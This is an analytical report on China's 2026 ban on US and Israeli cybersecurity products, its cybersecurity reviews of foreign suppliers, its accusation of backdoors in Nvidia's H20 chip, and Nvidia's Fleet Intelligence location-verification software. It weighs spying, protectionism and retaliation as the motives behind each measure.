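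Bloomberg saw the order in writing. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, reported that organisations had to check for the listed suppliers' products and replace any they found with Chinese technology in the first half of 2026. Officials accused the suppliers of ties to intelligence agencies, but gave no evidence and did not explain the security problems. Bloomberg also saw a securities regulator's notice, dated 19 December 2025, which said that recent work had found security problems in products from the American firewall maker Palo Alto Networks. The order therefore seems to have reached at least some companies through their industry regulator, weeks before the press heard of it.

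The list included two more firewall makers, Fortinet and Israel's Check Point, and VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many. It also included Imperva, although the French defence company Thales had bought it in 2023. Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty said they sold nothing in China. McAfee said it made products for families, not governments, and the head of the Israeli company Orca Security said nobody had notified him. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and VMware's owner, Broadcom, had more to lose because they had offices or support addresses in China, but they did not immediately comment.

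### How China reviews a foreign product

China already had a procedure for excluding foreign technology, called the cybersecurity review. It protects critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure could seriously harm the country, such as those run by banks, power companies and government agencies. The current rules, *网络安全审查办法* (Measures for Cybersecurity Review, 2021), took effect in February 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with twelve other government bodies and runs the review office. The other twelve include the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad, the commerce ministry, which responds to foreign trade restrictions, and the state planning commission, which promotes Chinese industry. For each of the three possible motives for a ban, there is therefore a ministry that might argue for it.

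Before buying a product, an operator of critical infrastructure must judge whether it could endanger national security, and apply for a review if so. The office can also start a review without an application. After one of the member bodies raises a concern, the office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, for approval to begin, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

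An earlier version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules required the buyer to make the supplier promise not to take users' data illegally or control their devices, and not to cut off deliveries or technical support without good reason. An American company cannot be sure of keeping the last promise, because the US government could forbid it to deliver, as it forbade chip factories to supply Huawei. A Chinese power company could therefore have a security reason to buy from a domestic supplier even if it expected no spying.

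### Micron and Intel

The American memory-chip maker Micron went through the full process in 2023. The office opened its review on 31 March and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed, so operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. The office cited security risks but did not explain them in detail, according to SC Media's *China reviews Palo Alto Networks products, citing security concerns*.

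Memory chips are an odd target for a government worried about spying. A chip that only stores data has no network connection to send it through, although altered firmware in a finished storage drive could tamper with files. But Micron's chips were easy to replace, because Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea sold close equivalents. The timing also suggests retaliation. China's review of Micron began on the day Japan, under American pressure, announced limits on its exports of chipmaking equipment. The verdict came on the last day of a summit where the G7 countries had criticised economic coercion, with China in mind.

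The ban hurt Micron beyond critical infrastructure, because other Chinese companies became wary of its products. The American commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader raised the case with Beijing, according to Geopolitechs. Micron later reportedly stopped supplying server chips to Chinese data centres.

China treated Intel more leniently. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with official backing, called for a review of Intel and complained of frequent flaws in its processors. By the end of July 2025 the government had taken no substantial action. Intel's processors ran a large share of China's computers, and replacing them would have been much harder than switching to another brand of memory. The regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip in July 2025 but did not open a review of that company either.

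### The review of Palo Alto Networks

On 6 August 2026, five weeks after the deadline in the January order, the office opened a formal review of the products Palo Alto Networks sells in China, according to China Daily's *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (2026). The one-sentence notice, as printed in UDN's *維護國家安全 大陸網信辦：對美國派拓公司在華產品實施網絡安全審查*, gives the legal basis and the general aim of protecting infrastructure but names no specific product or flaw. The office does not appear to have announced a result.

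The review suggests that Chinese organisations had not removed everything by the deadline. No official count of the replaced products seems to be public. Palo Alto Networks said the review did not affect its ability to support customers in the region, so it probably still had customers in China. It does not publish its Chinese sales, but the Asia-Pacific region, including Japan, India and Australia, brought in only about 12 percent of its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *PANW Stock Holds Near Record Highs Despite Fresh China Security Review*. The day after the review opened, Chen, Zhao and Yu of the research company Gartner advised security managers in *China's Review of Palo Alto Networks Signals Need for Cybersecurity Technology Review* (2026) to list the foreign technology they used. Managers who had followed the January order would already have listed at least some of it.

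Six months was a short deadline for a large organisation. Replacing a firewall means rewriting, in the new maker's format, every rule about which machines may connect to each other. If a bank has 3,000 such rules and its engineers can rewrite and test 50 a day, it needs 60 working days, or 12 weeks, before it can switch over. A mistake in a rule could block payments or leave an opening for an attacker.

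### Spying, protectionism or retaliation

Each explanation for the January order leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spying | After someone finds a flaw, or as distrust grows | Products with deep access, from distrusted countries | Few on sensitive networks |
| Preference for Chinese suppliers | Once good Chinese substitutes exist | Foreign suppliers of all nationalities | Products China cannot yet replace |
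| Retaliation or bargaining over trade | Soon after an American measure, or before talks | Companies whose losses Washington would notice | In return for concessions |

Fear of spying best explains why Israeli companies were on the list, because China had no trade conflict with Israel like the one it had with the United States. Israeli and American security companies employ many former intelligence officers. Israel has a similar fear of Chinese products. In 2025 its army banned Chinese cars from its bases because their cameras could gather intelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*.

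China also had good reason to worry about American firewalls. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that researchers linked to the NSA, and some worked against Fortinet's firewalls. But others worked against firewalls from Topsec, a Chinese company, so buying Chinese equipment would not necessarily have kept the NSA out. The securities regulator mentioned problems in Palo Alto Networks' products, which could explain why it acted in December 2025, but the press reports do not describe these problems, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were. The four companies that sold nothing in China had little opportunity to spy there, unless Chinese companies used their products through foreign branches.

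The instruction to buy Chinese replacements reflects a preference for Chinese suppliers, since products from other foreign countries could also have replaced the American and Israeli ones. China had followed this policy for years. In 2014 it dropped the American company Symantec and Russia's Kaspersky from a list of antivirus suppliers approved for government purchases. Three months before the securities regulator's notice, a tender from NUDT, a military university, *信息安全设备采购项目需求公示材料* (2025), required Chinese brands of security equipment. Substitutes were available because Chinese companies such as Huawei and H3C make products that compete with those of Palo Alto Networks. The reported list does not include Microsoft and Cisco, whose products are harder to remove from many networks.

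Protectionism alone would not explain why the authorities listed companies that had no Chinese sales for domestic rivals to take over, or why the reported list covers only American and Israeli suppliers. China's military purchasing system has also suspended or barred more than a dozen leading Chinese security companies since 2024, for reasons other than faulty products, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*.

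Trade retaliation is the weakest explanation for the January order. SC Media's *Chinese firms directed to not buy US, Israeli cybersecurity software* presents the order as Beijing's response to an American rule on Nvidia chip sales issued days earlier, on 13 January. But the securities regulator's notice was already more than three weeks old by then. The American rule also loosened restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*, so Beijing had little to retaliate against.

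China issued the order quietly, which makes it less likely that Beijing wanted something to trade away during President Trump's visit, then planned for April. A threat is useful in negotiations only if the other side knows about it. In June 2026, by contrast, China publicly announced sanctions on ten American companies in response to a US measure against Chinese technology companies, according to PBS News' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026).

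The August review of Palo Alto Networks looks more like retaliation. China had announced trade measures against American companies the day before, though the regulator did not say whether the two were connected, according to 韓 in *中國網信辦審查派拓網絡產品 稱涉關鍵信息基礎設施及國安風險*.

Beijing may also have wanted to punish security companies for publishing reports on Chinese hackers. That would explain why the reported list included Recorded Future, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, which often publish such reports but sell nothing in China. However, Microsoft was not on the list, though it had publicly blamed Chinese groups for the SharePoint attacks. The order does seem to have discouraged such reporting at least once. In February 2026 unnamed sources told Reuters that Palo Alto Networks' executives had softened a report on a hacking campaign that its researchers confidently traced to China. The executives were worried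 about the software ban and about Chinese retaliation against the company's staff or clients, according to Insurance Journal.

The January order most likely reflected both China's long-standing plan to replace foreign technology and its distrust of American and Israeli intelligence, which probably determined whose security products had to go first. These motives are hard to separate, because a government that trusts no foreign supplier will also buy domestic products for security reasons.

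A week after the order became public, China's foreign ministry complained that the European Union wanted to restrict Chinese companies "without any evidence", according to Beijing Review's *China says highly concerned about EU's cybersecurity package reportedly targeting China* (2026). China had itself published no evidence against the 16 suppliers.

### The American bans under the same test

The American ban on Kaspersky does not look like simple protectionism. Americans could still buy antivirus programs from Japan's Trend Micro, Romania's Bitdefender and Slovakia's ESET, which also compete with American products. A wish to punish Russia is harder to rule out. The first restrictions followed Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the ban on sales came during the war in Ukraine. But those events also gave American officials better reasons to fear Russian spying, so the timing fits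 both explanations.

Protectionism is also a poor explanation for the restrictions on Huawei, because the United States had no major maker of 5G base stations to protect. There is more evidence that it used restrictions on Chinese companies in bargaining. In 2018 President Trump eased penalties that had nearly shut down ZTE, after discussing the company with China's leader, Xi Jinping. A year later he said that Huawei could be part of a trade deal. Both cases concerned what American companies could sell to ZTE and Huawei. The ban on federal purchases of the two companies' equipment stayed in place, as one would expect if the government really feared spying.

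The motive is less clear in a newer case. In July 2026 China's foreign ministry accused the United States of protectionism for banning imports of humanoid robots, according to CCPIT's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). A robot with cameras and a network connection could spy on the people around it, but American companies also make such robots and would benefit from less Chinese competition. Knowing whether the United States allows imports of similarly equipped Japanese and South Korean robots would help in judging the motive.

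## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator published no technical finding, but cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to reveal their location and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said the technology was ready. This gave China good reason to worry about what the United States might require in future chips, but nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a backdoor. American export controls and China's support for its own chipmakers probably cost Nvidia more Chinese sales than the accusation did.

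### A chip that Washington blocked and then released

AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful GPUs to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slimmed-down version of its H100, according to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

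In April 2025 the US government blocked the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold chips. The government reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the government wanted China to stay "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. He and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that these remarks made people in China much more sceptical of the chip.

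Other American politicians wanted to track exported chips. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. One sponsor, the Democratic congressman and physicist Bill Foster, said "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, the Trump administration told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern.

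Two days before the plan came out, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that the makers of some foreign chips, devices and software might have built backdoors into them. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. Nvidia was meanwhile preparing for large sales. In the week of the summons, DW cited a Reuters report that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC.

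### The regulator's reasoning

The notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China is only a few sentences long. In Geopolitechs' translation, the regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips had recently been "exposed for having serious security issues" and mentioned the American lawmakers' call for "tracking and location" features. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". On this basis, it told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The official English report, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is slightly more cautious and calls the security risks "alleged".

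A technology can be mature without being built into the H20. The regulator did not name its experts, but Foster was probably one of them, and Chinese state media later cited him. He was arguing for a law requiring companies to add location checks. He would have had less need for one if the H20 had already been reporting its location to American officials. The chip might have had a secret function for this that he didn't know about, but then his remarks would not be evidence of it.

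The AI Action Plan, which the notice did not mention, would have been better evidence. Its reference to "existing" location features suggests that some chips already had functions that could help locate them, though such functions don't necessarily send anything to anyone.

Under Chinese law, the regulator can summon a company when it discovers a significant security risk, and the company must then deal with the problem. The summons itself is not a penalty. Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review, like the one Micron failed, was a greater threat to Nvidia because it could have barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the H20. The summons also left Nvidia to prove that its chip had no backdoor, which neither source code nor laboratory tests can fully establish.

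### Three ways to disable a chip

On 10 August Yuyuantiantan, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published the technical argument that the regulator had left out. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes a hidden shutdown circuit, a check at start-up and instructions hidden in software updates. It quotes an unnamed expert from Qi An Xin, one of the Chinese security companies to which Microsoft had given early warnings of flaws.

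The shutdown circuit would sit in the part of the H20 that manages its power. It could track hours of use, temperature or voltage, and cut the power at a preset value. Nvidia's designers would have to add it before manufacture, give it memory that keeps the count while the power is off, and hide all this from colleagues who test the design.

Yuyuantiantan gave the example of a chip that stops working after 500 hours, or about 21 days of continuous use. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since late 2023, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025), so owners would already have noticed such a limit. But a limit of 50,000 hours, almost six years, would not yet have taken effect.

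Engineers could look for the circuit by grinding a chip down and photographing each layer. A factory prints all chips of one design from the same patterns, so examining one chip might be enough. But without Nvidia's plans, engineers would struggle to recognise a small suspicious circuit among tens of billions of transistors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) assessed the known countermeasures against tampering in chip production and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

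Yuyuantiantan also argued that the United States could disable the H20 without "collateral damage", because Nvidia sold it almost only to China. But the H20 appears to use the same silicon as the H100, with parts switched off. A circuit hidden in that silicon would also be in the H100s in American data centres, and Nvidia would need some way to enable it only in the H20.

A start-up check would be easier to add, because it needs only a change to the firmware. Each time the chip started, the firmware would check for a permitted location or a valid authorisation, and without one the chip would run slowly or not at all. A chip cannot determine its location without outside signals, so testers could expose a location check by starting some H20s on an isolated network. A stored authorisation with an expiry date could work offline, but testers could expose it by setting the computer's clock forward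 a few years, unless the chip kept its own time. They could also copy and study the firmware, although encryption might make it unreadable.

The third route is CUDA, the software platform that more than four million developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Yuyuantiantan warned that an update could activate a hidden function, report the chip's location or collect files. This route is the most plausible of the three because it needs no secret hardware. The driver that connects the operating system to the GPU runs in the kernel, as antivirus software does, so a malicious version could do a lot of damage by itself.

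Chinese data centres can defend themselves better against a bad driver than Kaspersky's customers could against a bad detection rule. An old driver keeps working, so they can wait months before installing a new one. In that time they can test the new driver on a single machine, compare their copy with one downloaded in another country, and watch for unexpected network traffic. They can also keep the servers off the internet, which would stop the driver from sending data out.

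Yuyuantiantan offered no evidence that Nvidia had used any of these methods, such as a photograph of a circuit, an extract from the firmware or an example of a harmful update. It argued only that Nvidia could use them, as any supplier clearly could with driver updates. The American case against Kaspersky also rested on what the software could do. But American officials could point to Russian law, which obliged the company to cooperate with the security services, while Yuyuantiantan could point only to a bill that Congress had not passed.

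The article closed with complaints unrelated to spying, calling the H20 outdated and wasteful. It said the chip performs 0.37 trillion calculations per second for each watt of power, while the Chinese standard for energy-saving chips is 0.5. The figure matches the chip's published specifications of 148 trillion calculations per second at 400 watts. The chip's efficiency is low largely because American export limits forced Nvidia to cut its computing power. These are fair reasons not to buy an H20, but including them suggests that the article was meant to discourage purchases whether or not the chip had a backdoor.

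### What CNAS had proposed

Yuyuantiantan took much of its argument from an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* recommended building controls into AI chips to help enforce export rules and future international agreements.

Yuyuantiantan wrote that Nvidia's chips already had most of the necessary functions, which was close to CNAS's statement that chips from Nvidia and other leading companies had "many of the features needed". But CNAS's examples were ordinary security features, such as the one that stops unauthorised apps from running on an iPhone, and it noted that AI chips had only some of the components its design required. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the system secure enough. Nvidia was already selling the H20 when CNAS published this, so the plan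 cannot have influenced the chip's hardware.

Yuyuantiantan called the proposed features "backdoors" and left out that CNAS had explicitly rejected secret monitoring and "back doors". It also treated the think tank's recommendations as a US government design.

However, its account of what CNAS calls an operating licence was accurate. A chip with this feature would stop working unless its maker or a regulator regularly issued it a new licence key. The feature would be a kill switch but not a backdoor, because the buyer would know about it. CNAS suggested sending an early version as a firmware update to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. A Chinese official who read this had good reason to worry about future updates to the H20.

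CNAS also proposed giving companies that added the security features better access to export markets, perhaps including easier sales to lower-risk customers in China. Yuyuantiantan hinted that the H20's release in July 2025 was part of such a bargain. The arrangement that the Trump administration announced in August would instead give the government 15 percent of the proceeds from H20 sales to China, according to Fortune (2025).

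### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons and replied at length on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips contained none of these and never should. It argued that hackers would find and exploit any built-in shutdown function. It accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but compared a compulsory kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

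The post was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, since the proposals for compulsory controls came from American politicians. It is weak evidence about the H20, because a company with a backdoor to hide would have issued the same denial. Nvidia did not publish test results for the chip or invite outside inspectors to examine it. The company had a strong commercial reason to stay honest, because the discovery of one backdoor would frighten customers in every country. But that would not stop an intelligence service from planting one without Nvidia's knowledge.

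Both Nvidia and Yuyuantiantan cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call in encrypted form. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves, recover the call's key and listen.

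In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how callers could get round this. The receiving chip accepted any block with a correct 16-bit checksum, so a caller who tried random blocks would find an acceptable fake after about 65,536 attempts. The chips would then encrypt the call without giving investigators a usable key. Few people wanted a phone that the government could unlock, and the project failed within about three years.

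Nvidia used the Clipper episode to argue that built-in government access makes products less secure and drives customers away. Nvidia was right that a central store of keys would have attracted thieves, but the flaw Blaze discovered helped callers avoid surveillance and did not let strangers listen in. Yuyuantiantan claimed that Clipper's failure taught the United States to install its backdoors secretly, but the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG since 1970, more than twenty years before Clipper.

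The US government announced Clipper, and buyers could refuse it. Clipper is therefore a useful precedent for the Chip Security Act, which would also impose a publicly known control, but it is not evidence either way about whether the H20 has a hidden one.

### What the sceptics doubted

Paul Triolo, an American consultant who follows Chinese technology, said he was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor, because the regulator had given so little detail. A reader quoted him in the comments under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Other readers there objected that a GPU sits inside a server and does not normally handle the network connection, so a shutdown command would depend on other parts of the machine. They added that military computers, which the United States would most want to disable, are often on isolated networks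 that no command could reach. One reader also asked why the regulator had relied on AI experts instead of security specialists.

These objections work well against a remote command but less well against a timer, which needs no connection. The chip could also be designed to stop when it no longer received a regular signal. That would disable chips on an isolated network, but every honest customer with such a network would also see their chips fail and complain.

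No one has reported a mass shutdown of H20s, but this is only weak evidence that the chips are safe. A shutdown would reveal that the chips had a backdoor and ruin Nvidia's business abroad, so the United States would probably save it for a war or a similar crisis. A function that secretly transmitted data would be more useful in peacetime, but would also give network monitors more chances to detect it.

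### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of firms in the weeks before 12 August discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The warnings were strongest for government and national security work. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter from late July to late October, and Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025) reported that data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil".

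In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent payment to the US government. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Both chips belong to the Hopper family and use CUDA software, so most of Yuyuantiantan's suspicions about the H20 would also apply to the H200.

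The United States also had an extra opportunity to tamper with the H200. Each chip had to pass through American territory for inspection before going to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA intercepted shipments of network equipment to install spying tools. If the Chinese government was worried mainly about backdoors, it should therefore have trusted the H200 less than the H20.

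China's reported response had more to do with Chinese chipmakers. Officials considered making companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200. By July 2026, officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that the companies could get limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to run the models on Chinese processors. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, attributes the limits to concern about dependence on American technology.

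This makes sense as industrial policy, because Chinese chips could not yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training. It is odd as protection against spying, since training exposes a company's data and new model weights to the chip. Fear of a kill switch explains it better, because a shutdown during training would delay a model, but a shutdown of the chips that run it would cut off everyone using it.

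On 26 August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200 shipments to China had made up less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The company's forecast included no revenue from such chips in China. The Standard, using a Reuters report, later described the Chinese revenue as "near zero". But Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $89 billion that quarter, so "less than 1 percent" could still mean several hundred million dollars.

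Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips to China then recovered briefly, reaching $2.4 billion in the following quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

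Pressure from Beijing or Washington could explain Nvidia's decision to stop shipments. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia was also under scrutiny in Washington after press reports linked its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. The US government had tightened its rules on chip exports to other countries the day before Kress spoke.

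### How much the accusation cost Nvidia

The quarterly figures help to separate the accusation from the other causes:

| Quarter ending | American position | Chinese position | Nvidia's reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 blocked, then first licences | Summons came four days after the quarter ended | No H20 revenue from China |
| October 2025 | H20 allowed with a licence | Summons and notices against the H20 | About $50 million of H20s |
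| July 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | Limited purchases | H200s worth less than $890 million to China |
| October 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | Limited purchases, with large shipments held in Hong Kong | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China |

H20 sales to China had stopped before the summons, so the accusation cannot have caused the halt. It may have prevented a recovery in the next quarter, when American licences were available, but American policy was still uncertain. At the end of August 2025 the American government had not yet published a rule for collecting its 15 percent, and Nvidia had left H20 sales to China out of its forecast. The Chinese notices probably mattered more than the summons, and officials could have sent them without mentioning backdoors.

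China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 13 percent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. That decline can make the damage done by either government look larger than it was, because Chinese sales rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion while sales elsewhere grew much faster. The American block on the H20 in April 2025 did more obvious harm. Nvidia said it would have sold $2.5 billion more in a single quarter without the restrictions.

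The accusation probably most affected ministries and state-owned companies, whose managers would take a personal risk by buying a chip that the regulator had publicly questioned. Private companies were still eager to buy from Nvidia. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to CNA. At the end of that month, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. The buyers either did not believe the backdoor claim or thought the computing power was worth the risk.

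## How Nvidia's location checks became a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that could show customers where their AI chips were running. On 30 November 2026 the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use this software, called Fleet Intelligence. This lets the US export-control agency audit where their chips are, with the aim of stopping smuggling to China. The software sends data to an American company, and many foreign customers no longer have a free choice about installing it. It is not the hidden backdoor that China's internet regulator suspected in the H20, because Nvidia has described it publicly and says it cannot change how a chip works.

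### How a chip proves where it is

Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually from how long its signed replies take to reach known servers. It relies on attestation, in which the chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement that identifies the chip and the software it runs.

Suppose a cloud company may use a certain chip only in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A server in Singapore could check on it as follows:

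1. The server sends the chip a long random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and returns the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds.

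Timing shows only that a chip is within a certain distance, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The chip is usually much closer than that limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

A smuggler who has taken the chip to Shenzhen can delay its replies, but that only makes it look even farther from Singapore. The smuggler can't speed the replies up to make it look nearer, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. Radio signals travel through the air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light does in fibre, so a cautious server would set the limit at 600 km, which still rules out Hainan.

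If an honest owner's network is slow, a chip in Johor might take 20 milliseconds to answer, a delay long enough that the chip could also have been in Hainan. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling.

The method also fails if someone gets the key out of the chip. A computer in Johor could then answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by measurable features of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of the chips, but only in small tests.

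Replies to several servers narrow the area further. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait.

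### Why inspectors want signed replies

The older way to check on a chip is to visit it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, calls visits effective but too expensive to make routinely. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner can stage them or generate the footage with AI.

In-person inspections can also fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors described a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The prosecutors also alleged that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An inspector who only counts servers may accept a replica, but a replica with no chip inside cannot sign a cryptographic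 challenge.

CSET compared the costs and benefits and recommended timing checks backed by a small number of visits. This combination makes sense because a visit can establish where a chip is when its reply is slow, and signed replies make it harder to pass off a replica as the real chip.

Neither method shows who is using the chip. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a newspaper report that one Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, had remote access to about 2,300 chips.

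### From an optional tool to a requirement

An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the new software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. It would work first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to keep large data centres running well, and stressed that customers would install it themselves and that Nvidia's chips had no tracking hardware. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software looked weak as a measure against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

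Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The first reported pressure to use it came in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

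By then Congress was looking much harder at how Nvidia's chips reached China. New Commerce Department rules took effect on 19 November. They aim to stop Chinese companies from getting round export limits by renting chips abroad, and they require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Eleven days later Nvidia extended the Fleet Intelligence requirement to specialised AI cloud companies everywhere outside the United States. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites.

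Few American server companies with customers in Malaysia could refuse to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at one such company, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for buyers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would certainly install the software if it helped.

Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would begin, which chips it covered, what would happen to operators that refused, or whether the US government would receive data outside audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalties.

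Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In October a company spokesperson mentioned "tens of millions" in approved countries. If both figures count the same kinds of chip, the software covers roughly 1 percent of them or less.

### What the software collects

Fleet Intelligence runs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records how hard the chips are working, their temperature, power use and memory traffic, any errors, and the state of the connections between them. It also checks their driver and firmware versions, and sends all this data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view it.

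The same agent handles attestation. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the chip's current configuration, and the chip signs them. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values for genuine, unaltered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats this check daily or whenever the operator requests it.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the older H100 and H200 but does not use attestation to verify their identity. The hardware is probably not the obstacle, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed, signed replies on H100s.

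Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change how a server or chip works. If so, Nvidia could not use it to send a shutdown command. Customers can check part of this claim because Nvidia has published the source code as *fleet intelligence agent*. They can read it, compile it themselves and watch what it sends. They can't inspect the Nvidia servers that receive the data, and the root of trust for attestation also belongs to Nvidia. A later version could do more, but customers could read the changes before installing it, unless Nvidia made quick updates part of the requirement.

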